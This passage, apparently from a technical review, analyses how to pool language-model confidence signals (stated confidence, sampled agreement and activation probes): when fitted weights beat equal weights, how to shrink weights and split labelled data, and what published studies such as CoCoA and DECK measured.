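Fitting w is then a regression of y − p₂ on the gap d. Let V be the residual variance, which is the pool's Brier score at the best weight, and let D be the average of d². With n labelled answers, the standard result for least squares is

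var(fitted w) ≈ V / (nD)

An error in a weight raises the Brier score by the squared error times D. This increase is Claeskens and colleagues' extra term. The expected squared error is V/(nD), so estimating one weight raises the Brier score by V/(nD) × D = V/n on average, because D, which reflects the gap between the channels, cancels out.

Equal weights have a fixed cost instead, (w* − ½)² × D, where w* is the best weight. Fitted weights are better on average once

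n > V / ((w* − ½)² × D)

For the stated number and the probe, w* is 0.214, D is 0.0448 and V is 0.14 + 0.0123 = 0.1523. Equal weights add 0.286² × 0.0448 = 0.00366 to the error, so a fitted weight needs about 0.1523 / 0.00366 ≈ 42 labelled answers to match equal weights. For sampled agreement and the probe, w* is 0.312, D is 0.01384 and V is 0.1531. Equal weights add only 0.188² × 0.01384 = 0.00049, so a fitted weight needs about 313 labelled answers.

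| Pair | Cost of equal weights | Labels to beat equal weights | Labels to beat the probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and probe | 0.0037 | 42 | 74 |
| Sampled and probe | 0.0005 | 313 | 114 |

The last column compares V/n with the best pool's gain over the probe. For the stated number and the probe, equal weights give an error variance of 0.0160, which is worse than the probe alone, so a fitted pool can beat equal weights and still be worse than the probe. With fewer than 74 labels, the probe alone is the better choice. For sampled agreement and the probe, equal weights beat the probe without any labels for fitting, and they remain the best choice up to about 313 labels.

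Each additional free weight adds roughly another V/n to the error. A pool of all three channels has two free weights, because the sum of the weights determines the third. It needs about 190 labels to beat equal weights.

The formula behind these counts treats the residual variance as the same for every answer, although outcomes are noisier when the chance of being right is near one half. It also assumes that the answers are independent, that the channels' errors average zero, and that n is large. If the gaps between the channels follow a normal distribution, the added error is V/(n − 2), which raises the two counts to 44 and 315. The counts exclude labels used to train the probe or recalibrate the channels.

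On average, fitted weights break even with equal weights when the standard error of the fitted weight equals the distance from the best weight to one half. At that point, fitted weights do better in about 68% of samples, but their losses in the other 32% are large enough to cancel the gains. With 100 labels, the weight on sampled agreement has a standard error of 0.33, so an estimate of 0.31 is compatible with a true weight of zero or 0.6.

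### Differences too small to detect

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual tests often fail to detect an advantage for fitted weights when one exists. Its simulations used half of the observations for fitting and half for testing. When the best weight was 0.25, the standard test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. When the best weight was slightly different from one half, the test detected the difference in squared error about 1% of the time, even with 5,000 observations. A version with corrected critical values detected it 65% of the time.

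The example shows why detection is so hard. Moving the weight by an amount δ changes the squared error on a single answer by roughly 2δ√(DV), up or down, but changes the average by only δ²D. For the average change to reach twice its standard error, the test set needs

n = 16V / (δ²D)

answers. With δ = w* − ½, this is sixteen times the break-even count. Confirming that the best weights beat equal ones takes about 670 test answers for the stated number and the probe, and about 5,000 for sampled agreement and the probe. Even then, about half of such tests would miss the difference. A study with 500 questions that finds "no significant difference" between weightings has therefore learned very little about which is better.

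Frazier and colleagues recommend fitting the individual forecasts and the weights in a single step. On daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, the average log score (higher is better) was 3.3481 for equal weights, 3.3459 for weights fitted in the usual two steps and 3.3596 for the single-step fit. Confidence channels leave less to fit jointly, because the stated number and the samples come from a model that is already trained, and logistic regression on the log-odds already fits a Platt-style correction together with the weights. Only the probe has many parameters left to fit, and its thousands of weights could easily overfit if they were fitted on the same few hundred answers as the pooling weights. The theorem behind the single-step method also concerns very large samples.

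### Shrinking towards equal weights

There is no need to choose between equal and fitted weights, since a compromise usually beats both. For two channels, use

w = ½ + k(fitted w − ½)

where k is between 0 and 1. Minimising the expected error gives k = n / (n + n₀), where n₀ is the break-even count. With 200 labels, k is 0.83 for the stated number and the probe, and 0.39 for sampled agreement and the probe.

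Nobody knows n₀ exactly, because it depends on the best weight. Cross-validation can choose k, but the small differences that significance tests fail to detect also make that choice noisy. A reasonable default is k = ½, halfway between equal and fitted weights. By the same approximations, it beats both whenever n is between a third of n₀ and three times n₀, or about 100 to 940 labels for sampled agreement and the probe.

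With more channels, a penalty has the same effect. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) describes Diebold and Shin's 2019 method, which penalises weights for moving away from the simple average. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses the more general penalty Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)², where the sᵢ are any weights that seemed sensible beforehand, such as equal weights or the weights that suited the previous version of the model.

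Logistic regression software normally shrinks weights towards zero, which is the wrong target here because it pulls every pooled probability towards the base rate. A better method is to fit a constant and a single multiplier for the average log-odds, then penalise each channel's weight for departing from the equal weight that the multiplier gives every channel.

Equal weights are a bad target if one channel is nearly worthless. Qian and colleagues suggest treating the simple average as one more candidate forecast, alongside the individual forecasts and the fitted pool. Trying only to match the best candidate adds estimation error that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while trying to find the best weights adds error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasts.

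### Dividing the labelled answers

The probe looks almost perfect on the answers it trained on, so weights fitted to those answers would favour it far too much. Each stage therefore needs its own questions. With 3,000 labelled questions, a possible division is:

| Questions | Use |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Training the probe |
| 300 | Recalibrating each channel |
| 500 | Fitting and shrinking the weights, then recalibrating the pool |
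| 1,200 | Testing, once |

The test set is the largest because it takes about 16 × 74, or nearly 1,200, answers to confirm that the best pool of stated and probe confidence improves on the probe alone. Recalibration needs fewer. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* sets a target of cutting calibration error to below 65% of its original level. Reaching it took 10 labelled items per group for temperature scaling, 20 for Platt scaling and 80 for isotonic regression. But the number needed varies with the task. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, two sets of school arithmetic problems needed more labelled examples than the other sets to give stable results.

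When labels are scarce, cross-fitting wastes fewer of them. It divides the questions into five parts, fits the probe and the maps on four, and scores the fifth. This is repeated until every question has scores from a fit that didn't include it. Those scores can then be used to fit the weights. The test questions are not used in any of these steps.

The Platt curve that corrects the linear pool's underconfidence should use cross-fitted pooled scores from the 500 weighting questions, never the test questions.

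The resampling that measures uncertainty must be by question, like the divisions of the data, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. With ten answers to each of 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the Brier differences within a question, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182 independent ones. An interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent is less than half as wide as it should be. The n in V/n shrinks in a similar way.

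Resampling the test questions gives a reliable interval for the difference in Brier score between the pool and its rival. Each repetition draws 1,200 questions at random from the test set, with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question drawn, and computes the difference between the two scores on that sample. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Comparing both methods on the same questions makes the estimated difference much more precise. In the example, with 1,000 independent test answers, a single Brier score has a standard error of roughly 0.008. The difference between the best stated-and-probe pool and its equal-weight version has a standard error of only 0.0015, because most of the chance variation affects both scores in the same way.

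### A fair rival

The combined estimate should beat the best single measure of confidence (stated, sampled or internal). That measure should be chosen using the same questions that were used to set the weights, because choosing it on the test set would favor whichever measure happened to score well there by chance.

The two should also use about the same amount of computation. The computation used for sampled agreement could instead go toward drawing more samples in a pure sampling method, or sending some questions to a larger model. In the example, adding sampled agreement to the other two channels improves the Brier score by only 0.0005, so the extra computation is hard to justify.

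Adding another confidence signal may not improve the combined estimate. *Pinocchio* (2026) is a trained confidence estimator for models that outsiders can access only through their text output. Platt scaling on about 100 labelled answers per model cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050. Adding the model's stated confidence as another input brought no consistent further benefit.

### When the subject or the model changes

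A new subject or model version can upset each channel's calibration, which most people know to check. It can also change the correlation between the channels' errors, which is harder to notice. Suppose that on a new subject the stated number and the probe remain perfectly calibrated and keep the same Brier scores, but their error correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Checking each channel separately would find nothing wrong, yet the old weights of 0.21 and 0.79 now give the combined estimate an error variance of 0.0164, which is worse than the 0.0144 for the probe alone.

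Equal weights would not help in this case, since their error variance would be 0.0220. They work better under other kinds of change. Qian and colleagues found in simulations that a simple average can beat elaborate weights when the process behind the data changes, because the elaborate weights were fitted to records that no longer apply.

A change in the gap between the channels can serve as a warning without any labels. In the example, the average squared gap D falls from 0.0448 to 0.0208 when the correlation rises. A shift of that size means something has changed, but a change in the size of the errors could equally produce it, and only new labelled answers can distinguish the two causes.

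When the subject changes, the probe may still rank answers well, so it is best to use the first 100 or so new labels for recalibration. Until more labels arrive, Su and colleagues' penalty can keep the weights near their old values, which serve as the sᵢ. A new model version requires more work because its activations are different and the old probe no longer applies. *Pinocchio* doesn't depend on activations and lost only a little AUROC on a model left out of its training, so its ranking of answers carried over better than its calibration.

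### Checks before use

The first check is a reliability plot, which groups the test answers by pooled probability into ten groups of equal size and shows each group's share correct against its mean probability. With 120 answers in a group, a share near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.037, so a gap of five percentage points between the two is unremarkable. A run of groups on the same side of the diagonal is more worrying than one stray point.

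The next figure to report is the pooled estimate's gain in Brier score over the best single channel, with its interval. If the interval includes zero, the data don't show that pooling helps, and the method that needs less compute is the sensible choice. Someone who tries several pools should expect one to look good by chance. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) used 2,000 resamples to compare a model's checks of its own answers with token probability. It treats its intervals as exploratory because they cover many pairs of model and dataset without a correction for the number of comparisons.

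The results also need breaking down by subject. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), overconfidence depended on the task and was not a fixed property of each model. A combined estimate that is ten points too high on law and ten points too low on chemistry can look perfectly calibrated overall. The useful figure for each subject is the mean probability minus the share of correct answers, keeping the sign. With 100 answers in a subject, this figure has a standard error of about 0.04. Across twelve subjects, there is a more than 40% chance that at least one figure will be off by more than two standard errors through luck alone. A subject that looks miscalibrated therefore needs more labeled answers before it gets its own recalibration map.

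The same study counts how often a model gives a readable confidence. Answers without one must stay in the test, with a fallback estimate that combines the remaining channels. Excluding them may leave the test with easier questions than the system will face.

The last check is the error rate among the answers the system accepts, using a threshold fixed before the test. If 700 of the 1,200 answers score above a threshold of 0.8 and 63 of those are wrong, the error rate is 9%, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 11%. The share of answers accepted also matters, because a system can reach a low error rate by accepting almost nothing. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* reports the two together, as the share of answers a system can accept while keeping a guaranteed limit of 20% on errors.

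The average result can be good even when the threshold is badly set. If 80 of the accepted answers score between 0.80 and 0.85, and 24 of those are wrong, their error rate is 30%. With a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer and 1 for a check, accepting them carries an average penalty of 1.5 each, so they should have gone to the checker.

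## Measured gains from combining channels

Most published tests of combined confidence pair repeated sampling with one other channel and measure the result by AUROC. Chen and Mueller's BSDetector (2023) averaged the agreement among samples with the model's own verdict on its answer, scored 1 for correct, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for incorrect. Xiong and colleagues (2023) weighted each sampled answer by the model's stated confidence in it. Later studies tried more models and formulas, and the combination usually scored higher than the methods it was compared with, though the margin depends heavily on which methods those were.

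### Stated confidence and sampled agreement

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this pair on three open models that reason at length before they answer: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Of the 17 tasks, three were in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in a humanities group that included law, business and psychology.

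For each question, the researchers collected ten answers, each with a stated confidence. They repeatedly drew K of the ten at random, took the most common answer, and gave it two scores. Agreement was the share of the K samples with that answer, and stated confidence was the average confidence given in those samples. The combined score was the plain average of the two.

| AUROC | Stated, K = 1 | Stated, K = 2 | Agreement, K = 2 | Both, K = 2 | Stated, K = 8 | Agreement, K = 8 | Both, K = 8 |
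|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Science | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

The main result is a gain of 0.129 in mathematics, from 0.713 for one stated number to 0.842 for the combination with two samples. But the combination uses two answers instead of one, and averaging two stated numbers already gives 0.734. The second sample therefore accounts for 0.021 of the gain, and agreement between the samples accounts for the other 0.108. The total gain is 0.064 in both science and the humanities, and agreement accounts for 0.044 of it in science and 0.045 in the humanities.

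Even on the stricter comparison, the combination does better with two samples than either channel alone does with eight, in all three groups of tasks. The models could write up to 60,000 tokens per answer, so generating six fewer answers saves many tokens.

Much of the average gain in mathematics comes from one small test, though. The average counts three tasks equally, but one of them, a set of problems from the AIME school competition, has only 60 questions, while the other two have more than 1,300 each. Adding agreement raised AUROC from 0.672 to 0.895 on AIME, and from 0.811 to 0.855 and 0.719 to 0.777 on the other two tasks. Without AIME, the average gain from agreement is 0.051, close to the gains in the other subjects.

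Del and colleagues suggest that the channels complement each other best in mathematics because developers train reasoning models most heavily on it. The two-sample results give this idea little support if AIME is excluded. The gains from further samples fit it better, since going from two samples to eight improved the combined score more on each of the three mathematics tasks than on any other task.

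The wording of the confidence request also affected the baseline. The main experiment's prompt told the model to reflect on its own certainty. In a separate comparison of six ways to get a stated score, that prompt had an average AUROC of 0.694 in mathematics, compared with 0.732 for a plain request. With a better prompt, adding agreement would probably have improved the estimate less.

With two samples, agreement is either 1 if the answers match or 0.5 if they differ, in which case the method picks one at random. Agreement alone leaves many questions tied, and AUROC counts a tie as only half correct. Adding the stated numbers breaks the ties, which helps explain how two mediocre scores, 0.734 and 0.706, can produce a combined score of 0.842.

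It also helps to explain why the weight hardly mattered. The researchers varied the weight on agreement from 0 to 1 and found nearly the same AUROC everywhere except at the two ends, where one channel drops out. Suppose that all the stated numbers lie between 0.8 and 1. A matching pair then ranks above a differing pair whenever

weight / 2 > (1 − weight) × 0.2

which is true for any weight above 0.29. Every weight from there to just below 1 produces exactly the same ranking. With five or eight samples, agreement takes more values and the order can change with the weight, so the flat curves there are better evidence that equal weights are good enough for ranking.

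The rank correlation between the two channels rose with K and was lower in mathematics than elsewhere. Del and colleagues take the rise to mean that the channels hold different information early in sampling and converge later. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for at least part of the rise, because agreement measured from two samples is very noisy and noise lowers correlation. The combined score kept improving as the correlation rose, as expected if the extra samples were mostly removing noise.

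These figures don't measure calibration. The researchers left it out because stated numbers are often on the wrong scale and agreement is coarse when K is small. The raw average is badly calibrated. If one sample gives York at 0.85, the other gives Glasgow, and the method picks York, the score averages the stated confidence of 0.85 with the agreement of 0.5 to give 0.675. But at most one of two different answers can be right, so a random choice between them is right no more than half the time on average. Anyone who wants to use this score with a threshold has to recalibrate it first.

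### A case where stated confidence adds nothing

Ghosh and colleagues did not pool their channels, but their published figures are enough to calculate what one pool would have scored. Let B₁ and B₂ be the Brier scores of two channels, and D the average squared gap between their probabilities. By the identity for the squared error of an average, a linear pool with weight w on channel 1 has a Brier score of

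w·B₁ + (1 − w)·B₂ − w(1 − w)·D

After recalibration, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.1713 and sampled agreement had 0.1465. The gap between the two recalibrated estimates had a standard deviation of 0.114, so D, the mean squared gap, is about 0.013. With equal weights, the formula gives a combined Brier score of 0.156, which is worse than that of sampled agreement alone.

No other positive weight would help either. Even a small weight on the weaker channel lowers the Brier score only if D is larger than the difference between the two channels' Brier scores, and here D is 0.013 and the difference is 0.025. A logistic regression might still gain from the stated scores, because its weights don't have to sum to one.

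Differences in the models and in the quality of their stated confidence may help explain the contrast with Del and colleagues' results. Del and colleagues used larger models that reasoned at length and gave stated numbers that ranked answers better than agreement did on most tasks. The verbal labels in Ghosh and colleagues' study had low resolution. The relative quality of the channels also matters within Del and colleagues' results. On law questions with eight samples, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.594 and agreement 0.668, and combining them gave 0.681, only slightly more than agreement alone.

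Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a version of Xiong and colleagues' method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With five samples, the score is the sum of the stated confidences for the majority answer, divided by the sum of all five. If the model states 0.99 every time and three samples agree, the score is 2.97 / 4.95 = 0.6, which is the share of samples that agree. On the arithmetic set GSM8K, where single stated confidences averaged 98.8%, AUROC rose from 0.548 for one stated confidence to 0.736 for the weighted score. Nearly all of that improvement must come from the sampling, because the stated confidences varied so little. On TriviaQA, the weighted score's AUROC was only 0.690, no better than that of a single stated confidence and well below that of the samples' average similarity.

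### Multiplying token uncertainty by disagreement

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine token probability with sampling by multiplication:

uncertainty = token uncertainty × average disagreement

Token uncertainty can be −ln p, where p is the probability of the whole answer, or a length-adjusted version of it. To measure disagreement, the method has a smaller language model rate the answer's similarity to each sample from 0 to 1, subtracts each rating from one, and averages the results. It then multiplies token uncertainty by this average. Using −ln p, an answer with p = 0.5 and an average disagreement of 0.4 has an uncertainty of 0.69 × 0.4 = 0.28.

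Either factor can pull the product close to zero by itself, which is a poor property for reasoning models. Suppose a model's reasoning has already settled on York, so that p = 0.99 when it writes the word, but 40% of the samples disagree. The product is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. A second answer with p = 0.5 and only 5% disagreement gets 0.035, so CoCoA ranks the second answer as less trustworthy than York.

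Multiplying token uncertainty (−ln p) by disagreement worked better than adding them in the researchers' tests. They attribute this to the interaction between the two parts, but the difference in scale is another likely reason. For a long answer, −ln p can easily exceed 20, while disagreement never exceeds 1, so the sum is mostly token uncertainty. A product avoids this problem because rescaling either factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

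The tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarisation. The measure was the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards up to half of its answers, starting with the least trusted. Discarding answers at random scores 0, and discarding them in perfect order, from worst to best, scores 1.

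When the models always took their most probable next word, multiplying the token measure by disagreement improved it in all 27 combinations of three token measures, three models and three tasks. With −ln p as the token measure, the ratio on question answering rose from 0.409 to 0.451 for Llama, from 0.475 to 0.509 for Mistral and from 0.475 to 0.511 for Falcon. The ratio rose more on translation, by 0.11 to 0.15.

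The choice of token measure can matter more than the samples. In a second set-up, the researchers scored the most probable of several sampled answers. On question answering with Llama, perplexity, a length-adjusted token measure that needs no further samples, had a ratio of 0.532, compared with 0.484 for CoCoA with −ln p. It also did better for Mistral and Falcon. Combining perplexity with disagreement did better still on question answering, but slightly worse than perplexity alone on Llama's summaries (0.450 against 0.458).

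Hobelsberger and colleagues provide an independent comparison, with ten samples for CoCoA and −ln p as its token measure.

| Question set | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, CoCoA | ECE, token probability | ECE, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
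| GSM8K | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

The AUROC figures don't support their conclusion that CoCoA was the most reliable method overall. Averaged over the four sets, token probability scores 0.797 and CoCoA 0.790, and CoCoA needs ten more answers per question. CoCoA's two small leads could easily be due to chance, with samples of 500 and 310 questions. Its loss on GSM8K is larger. Vashurin and colleagues had warned that a general similarity measure may miss small slips in mathematical reasoning that change the result, and the GSM8K loss could be an example.

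CoCoA's advantage is in ECE, which was lower on three of the four sets. But the researchers converted both measures to scores by cutting off the extreme values and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1. A Platt curve fitted to labelled answers might have removed much of the difference without further samples.

### Fitted ensembles

With labelled answers, researchers can let the data choose among many scores. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, fit a weighted average with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Its members fall into three groups:

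- agreement among samples, measured by exact matches, by a model that looks for contradictions, by semantic entropy and by three kinds of text similarity;
- token probability, as the length-adjusted average and as the lowest probability of any token in the answer;
- verdicts of correct, incorrect or unsure, from the same model and from a different one.

A verdict from the same model is a coarse form of stated confidence. The agreement measures used 15 samples per question in addition to the original answer.

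*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* reports in its abstract that the ensemble beat the best individual score by AUROC in 18 of 24 comparisons, across six question sets and four models. The ensemble also had the higher F1 in 16 of the 24. F1 balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of right answers that the system accepts. These counts don't show the size of the differences, which were small for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. For that model, the ensemble's F1 was higher than the best single score's on one question set, equal on two and lower on three, and the two never differed by more than 0.04.

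The verdicts were weak in those tests. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, the better of the two verdicts had an AUROC of 0.51 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is almost exactly chance, while the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.88. Newer models may well judge answers better.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, repeated the exercise with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They used ten samples, added numerical stated confidence and P(True), and tried the weighted average, logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees. The best ensemble beat the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. On the 20 combinations with short answers, the gain in AUROC averaged 0.031 and ranged from −0.007 to 0.066.

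The baseline in that figure is the single score that did best on the test answers. Nobody could have picked it in advance, so the comparison is harder for the ensemble. But the ensemble figure is the best of four fitting methods, so it includes some luck too.

The gain also depended on which measures were combined. An ensemble of six measures computed from the token probabilities of one answer beat the best of the six in only 11 of 20 cases. All six summarise the same probabilities, so their errors probably overlap heavily. An ensemble that needed only text output beat the best text-only score in 19 of 20 cases, by 0.028 on average.

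Chauhan and colleagues describe the text-only ensembles as nearly as effective as the full ones. By number of wins they are. But the full ensembles had an average AUROC 0.033 higher, as much as the whole gain from ensembling, and the text-only ensembles did about as well as the best single score from the full set. Someone with access to token probabilities should therefore include them, even though a pool of token measures by itself is hardly worth fitting. (Differences of 0.01 in these results deserve little weight. In one case the best text-only score has a higher AUROC than the best score overall, which should be impossible if both come from the same answers.)

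Calibration also improved, with an ECE of at most 0.06 for the best ensemble in every setting. Much of this improvement probably comes from the labels, so a fairer test would have recalibrated each single score on the same labeled answers.

The weighted average and the logistic regression often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers, while the tree-based methods needed 300 to 500. With that many labels, the tree-based methods sometimes did better. On one set of mathematics problems, the weighted average levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.90 for both Gemini models. Unlike an average with fixed weights, a forest can give a score more weight in some situations than in others.

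Logistic regression was the best all-round choice in the 2026 study, but Bouchard and Chauhan had tried it a year earlier and found it worse than most of the individual scores. The 2026 version penalised large weights and chose the size of the penalty by cross-validation. This may explain the difference, because many of the scores measure nearly the same thing, and without a penalty their fitted weights can become large and erratic.

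The ensembles also kept most of their value when they were fitted on one dataset and tested on a related one, such as a second set of mathematics problems or of factual questions. They beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, and their AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of an ensemble fitted on the target dataset. The study did not try moving an ensemble from mathematics to factual questions, or from one language model to another.

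### Adding a probe

No published test seems to pool stated confidence, sampled agreement and a correctness probe, and then remove each in turn. Chauhan and colleagues worked with commercial models whose activations are private, and they list as an open question whether ensembles of internal measures could match sampling with less computation. The available evidence comes from studies that compare the channels or add a probe to something else.

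Probes usually do well in the side-by-side comparisons. The probe of Xi and colleagues beat stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and Brier score, across two model families and four question sets. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had the lowest Brier score of six confidence signals after Platt scaling, slightly ahead of the best signal computed from the model's output. The paper describes the probes as complementary to the output signals. They may be, but ranking the signals separately can't establish this, because two nearly identical signals could also rank first and second.

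When Xi and colleagues used their probe to choose among several sampled answers, it did about as well as majority voting. So the probe's large lead over stated confidence doesn't extend to sampling when the task is to pick the right answer to a given question. Pooling the two methods would still help if they make different mistakes, but their similar performance doesn't show whether they do.

The probe trained by Ghosh and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.1524, against 0.1465 for agreement. By the formula above, giving the probe a small weight would improve on agreement alone only if the average squared gap between the two is more than 0.0059, which means a typical gap of at least 0.077. Equal weights would need a typical gap of about 0.109. The paper doesn't report this gap, but anyone could quickly compute it from the released data. Because the probe was trained to predict the scatter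 of the samples, its errors are likely to overlap with those of agreement more than the errors of a probe trained to predict correctness would.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) measures what a probe adds to a classifier that uses features of the text. Adding the probe's score raised the text classifier's AUROC by 0.037 from 0.778 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and by 0.041 from 0.773 for one with 8 billion. The probes alone reached 0.814 and 0.809, and the combinations beat them by only 0.002 and 0.004. The probe therefore already covered nearly everything useful in the text features. It is unknown whether it also covers what repeated sampling reveals.

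*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* adds activations to signals that are easier to obtain, namely the answer's length, its token probability and the question's difficulty. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little when the test compared answers to different questions and the baseline included difficulty. They still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Sampled agreement is also a good guide to difficulty, so adding an activation probe to it may help little in deciding which questions to send to a checker, but more in choosing between two candidate answers.

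### Gains compared with their cost

The table lists the measured gains. The last column shows how many answers the model must write for each question, including the one it gives the user.

| Combination | Compared with | Change in AUROC | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence and agreement, mathematics | Stated confidence from the same answers | +0.108 (+0.051 without AIME) | 2 |
| Stated confidence and agreement, science | Stated confidence from the same answers | +0.044 | 2 |
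| Stated confidence and agreement, humanities | Stated confidence from the same answers | +0.045 | 2 |
| CoCoA, in Hobelsberger and colleagues' tests | Token probability | −0.052 to +0.014 | 11 |
| Fitted ensemble of all scores, short answers | Best single score | +0.031 on average | 11 |
| Fitted ensemble of text-only scores, short answers | Best text-only score | +0.028 on average | 11 |
| Probe and text features | Text features | +0.037 and +0.041 | 1 |

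The rows can't be ranked against each other because they differ in models, questions and baselines. It is easier to improve on stated confidence than on the best of twenty scores.

When only the model's text is available, the second answer gives the most improvement per extra answer. In Del and colleagues' tests, six further answers raised the combined AUROC by another 0.042 in mathematics, 0.018 in science and 0.021 in the humanities, or between 0.003 and 0.007 per answer. Token probabilities, where available, take almost no extra computation, so they belong in a fitted ensemble. CoCoA's results are too mixed to justify ten extra answers without a test on the task at hand. When the activations are available, the pair requiring the least computation would be a stated number and a correctness probe, since both need only one answer. The gain from that pair over the probe alone has not yet been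 measured.

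## Mistakes that every channel shares

Suppose Qwen3-14B had learned a falsehood about York so firmly that all ten samples answered "York", the word had a token probability near 1, and the model stated a confidence of 95. Suppose recalibration turned the stated, sampled and probe scores into 0.9 each. All three can be perfectly calibrated, with 90% of the answers at that score correct, even though this answer is wrong.

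With a base rate of 73% and r = 0.6, the log-odds pool turns three scores of 0.9 into 0.93. Treating the channels as conditionally independent would give 0.99. Both increases assume that the channels tend to be wrong on different answers. A memorised misconception breaks this assumption because one false association produces all the high scores. If the same 10% of answers scored 0.9 are wrong for every channel, the correct probability is still 0.9, which a linear pool would give.

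Measuring r doesn't solve the problem, because r describes pairs of channels and the danger is that all of them fail at once. The table shows two ways the high scores could be distributed across 100 wrong answers if each channel's score is classed as high or low.

| Channels with a high score | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one | 30 | 0 |
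| None | 60 | 70 |

In both cases, each channel gives 20 of the wrong answers a high score and each pair of channels shares 10 of them, so the correlation between any two channels is 0.375. If 150 correct answers are added with high scores from all three channels, 94% of the answers with three high scores are correct in case A and 100% in case B. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows more generally that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail together, so these joint failures have to be counted directly.

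### Sorting errors by what could detect them

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors into four types by whether repeated samples agree and whether the answer has a high token probability. The initials of the four types give the paper its name.

| | Samples differ | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: sampling or a judge can detect it | Entrenched: only a judge can detect it |
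| Low token probability | Confabulation: all three can detect it | Knotted: token probability or a judge can detect it |

A memorised misconception is an entrenched error. A judge, which is a language model that rates the answer, can detect it only if the judge didn't learn the same misconception.

Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind current models, on about 500 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA, HaluEval (built to provoke false answers) and the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. Six of the fifteen scores came from sampling, five from token probabilities (including P(True)) and four from judges, which were the three models themselves and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the scores used stated confidence; the closest was a model's rating of its own answer.

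The counts for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA give an idea of how common entrenched errors are. Of 205 wrong answers, the best sampling score flagged 142 and P(True) flagged 147, but 35 passed both checks. Those 35 were about 15% of the 237 answers that passed both.

Adding a judge helped more in some cases than in others. When the sampling score and the judge disagreed about Llama-3-8B's wrong answers on PopQA, 72% of the disagreements were over errors that the judge caught and sampling missed because the samples agreed. For GPT-4o, 70% were over confabulations that sampling caught and the judge missed.

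Chauhan also predicted that questions about popular subjects and unanswerable questions would fall mostly in the entrenched cell, and questions about obscure subjects mostly under confabulation. The predictions largely held, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The PopQA comparison includes correct answers, which also tend to have agreeing samples and high token probabilities. Models answer more questions correctly when the subject is popular, so correct answers may explain part of the result. The comparison also had only 45 questions about popular subjects. On the unanswerable questions, the sampling score for GPT-4o and Gemini measured word-for-word matching and was zero for every answer, so token probability alone placed 72% of GPT-4o's answers and 71% of Gemini's in the entrenched cell.

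### Unanswerable questions

For SelfAware, Chauhan counted a response as correct if it contained a phrase of doubt or refusal, such as "I don't know". Only 9.4% of GPT-4o's responses did. Thirteen of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.331, compared with 0.675 on TriviaQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating had the highest, at 0.528.

Part of this collapse comes from the grading. A response of "I don't know" may well get a low P(True), which is reasonable, but the grader marks the response correct, so the low score counts as a mistake. The figures are also noisy because there were only 47 correct responses, and only four of the thirteen were below chance by more than their margin of error. Even so, no score was reliably higher for honest refusals than for invented answers.

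Pooling the scores didn't help. Chauhan tried four strategies: the best judge alone, that judge combined with the best token score, that judge combined with the best sampling score, and a weighted average of the top three scores. Across the three models, AUROC stayed between 0.41 and 0.61. These strategies don't cover every weighting, but they worked elsewhere. On PopQA with GPT-4o, the weighted average raised AUROC to 0.857, from 0.789 for the best judge alone.

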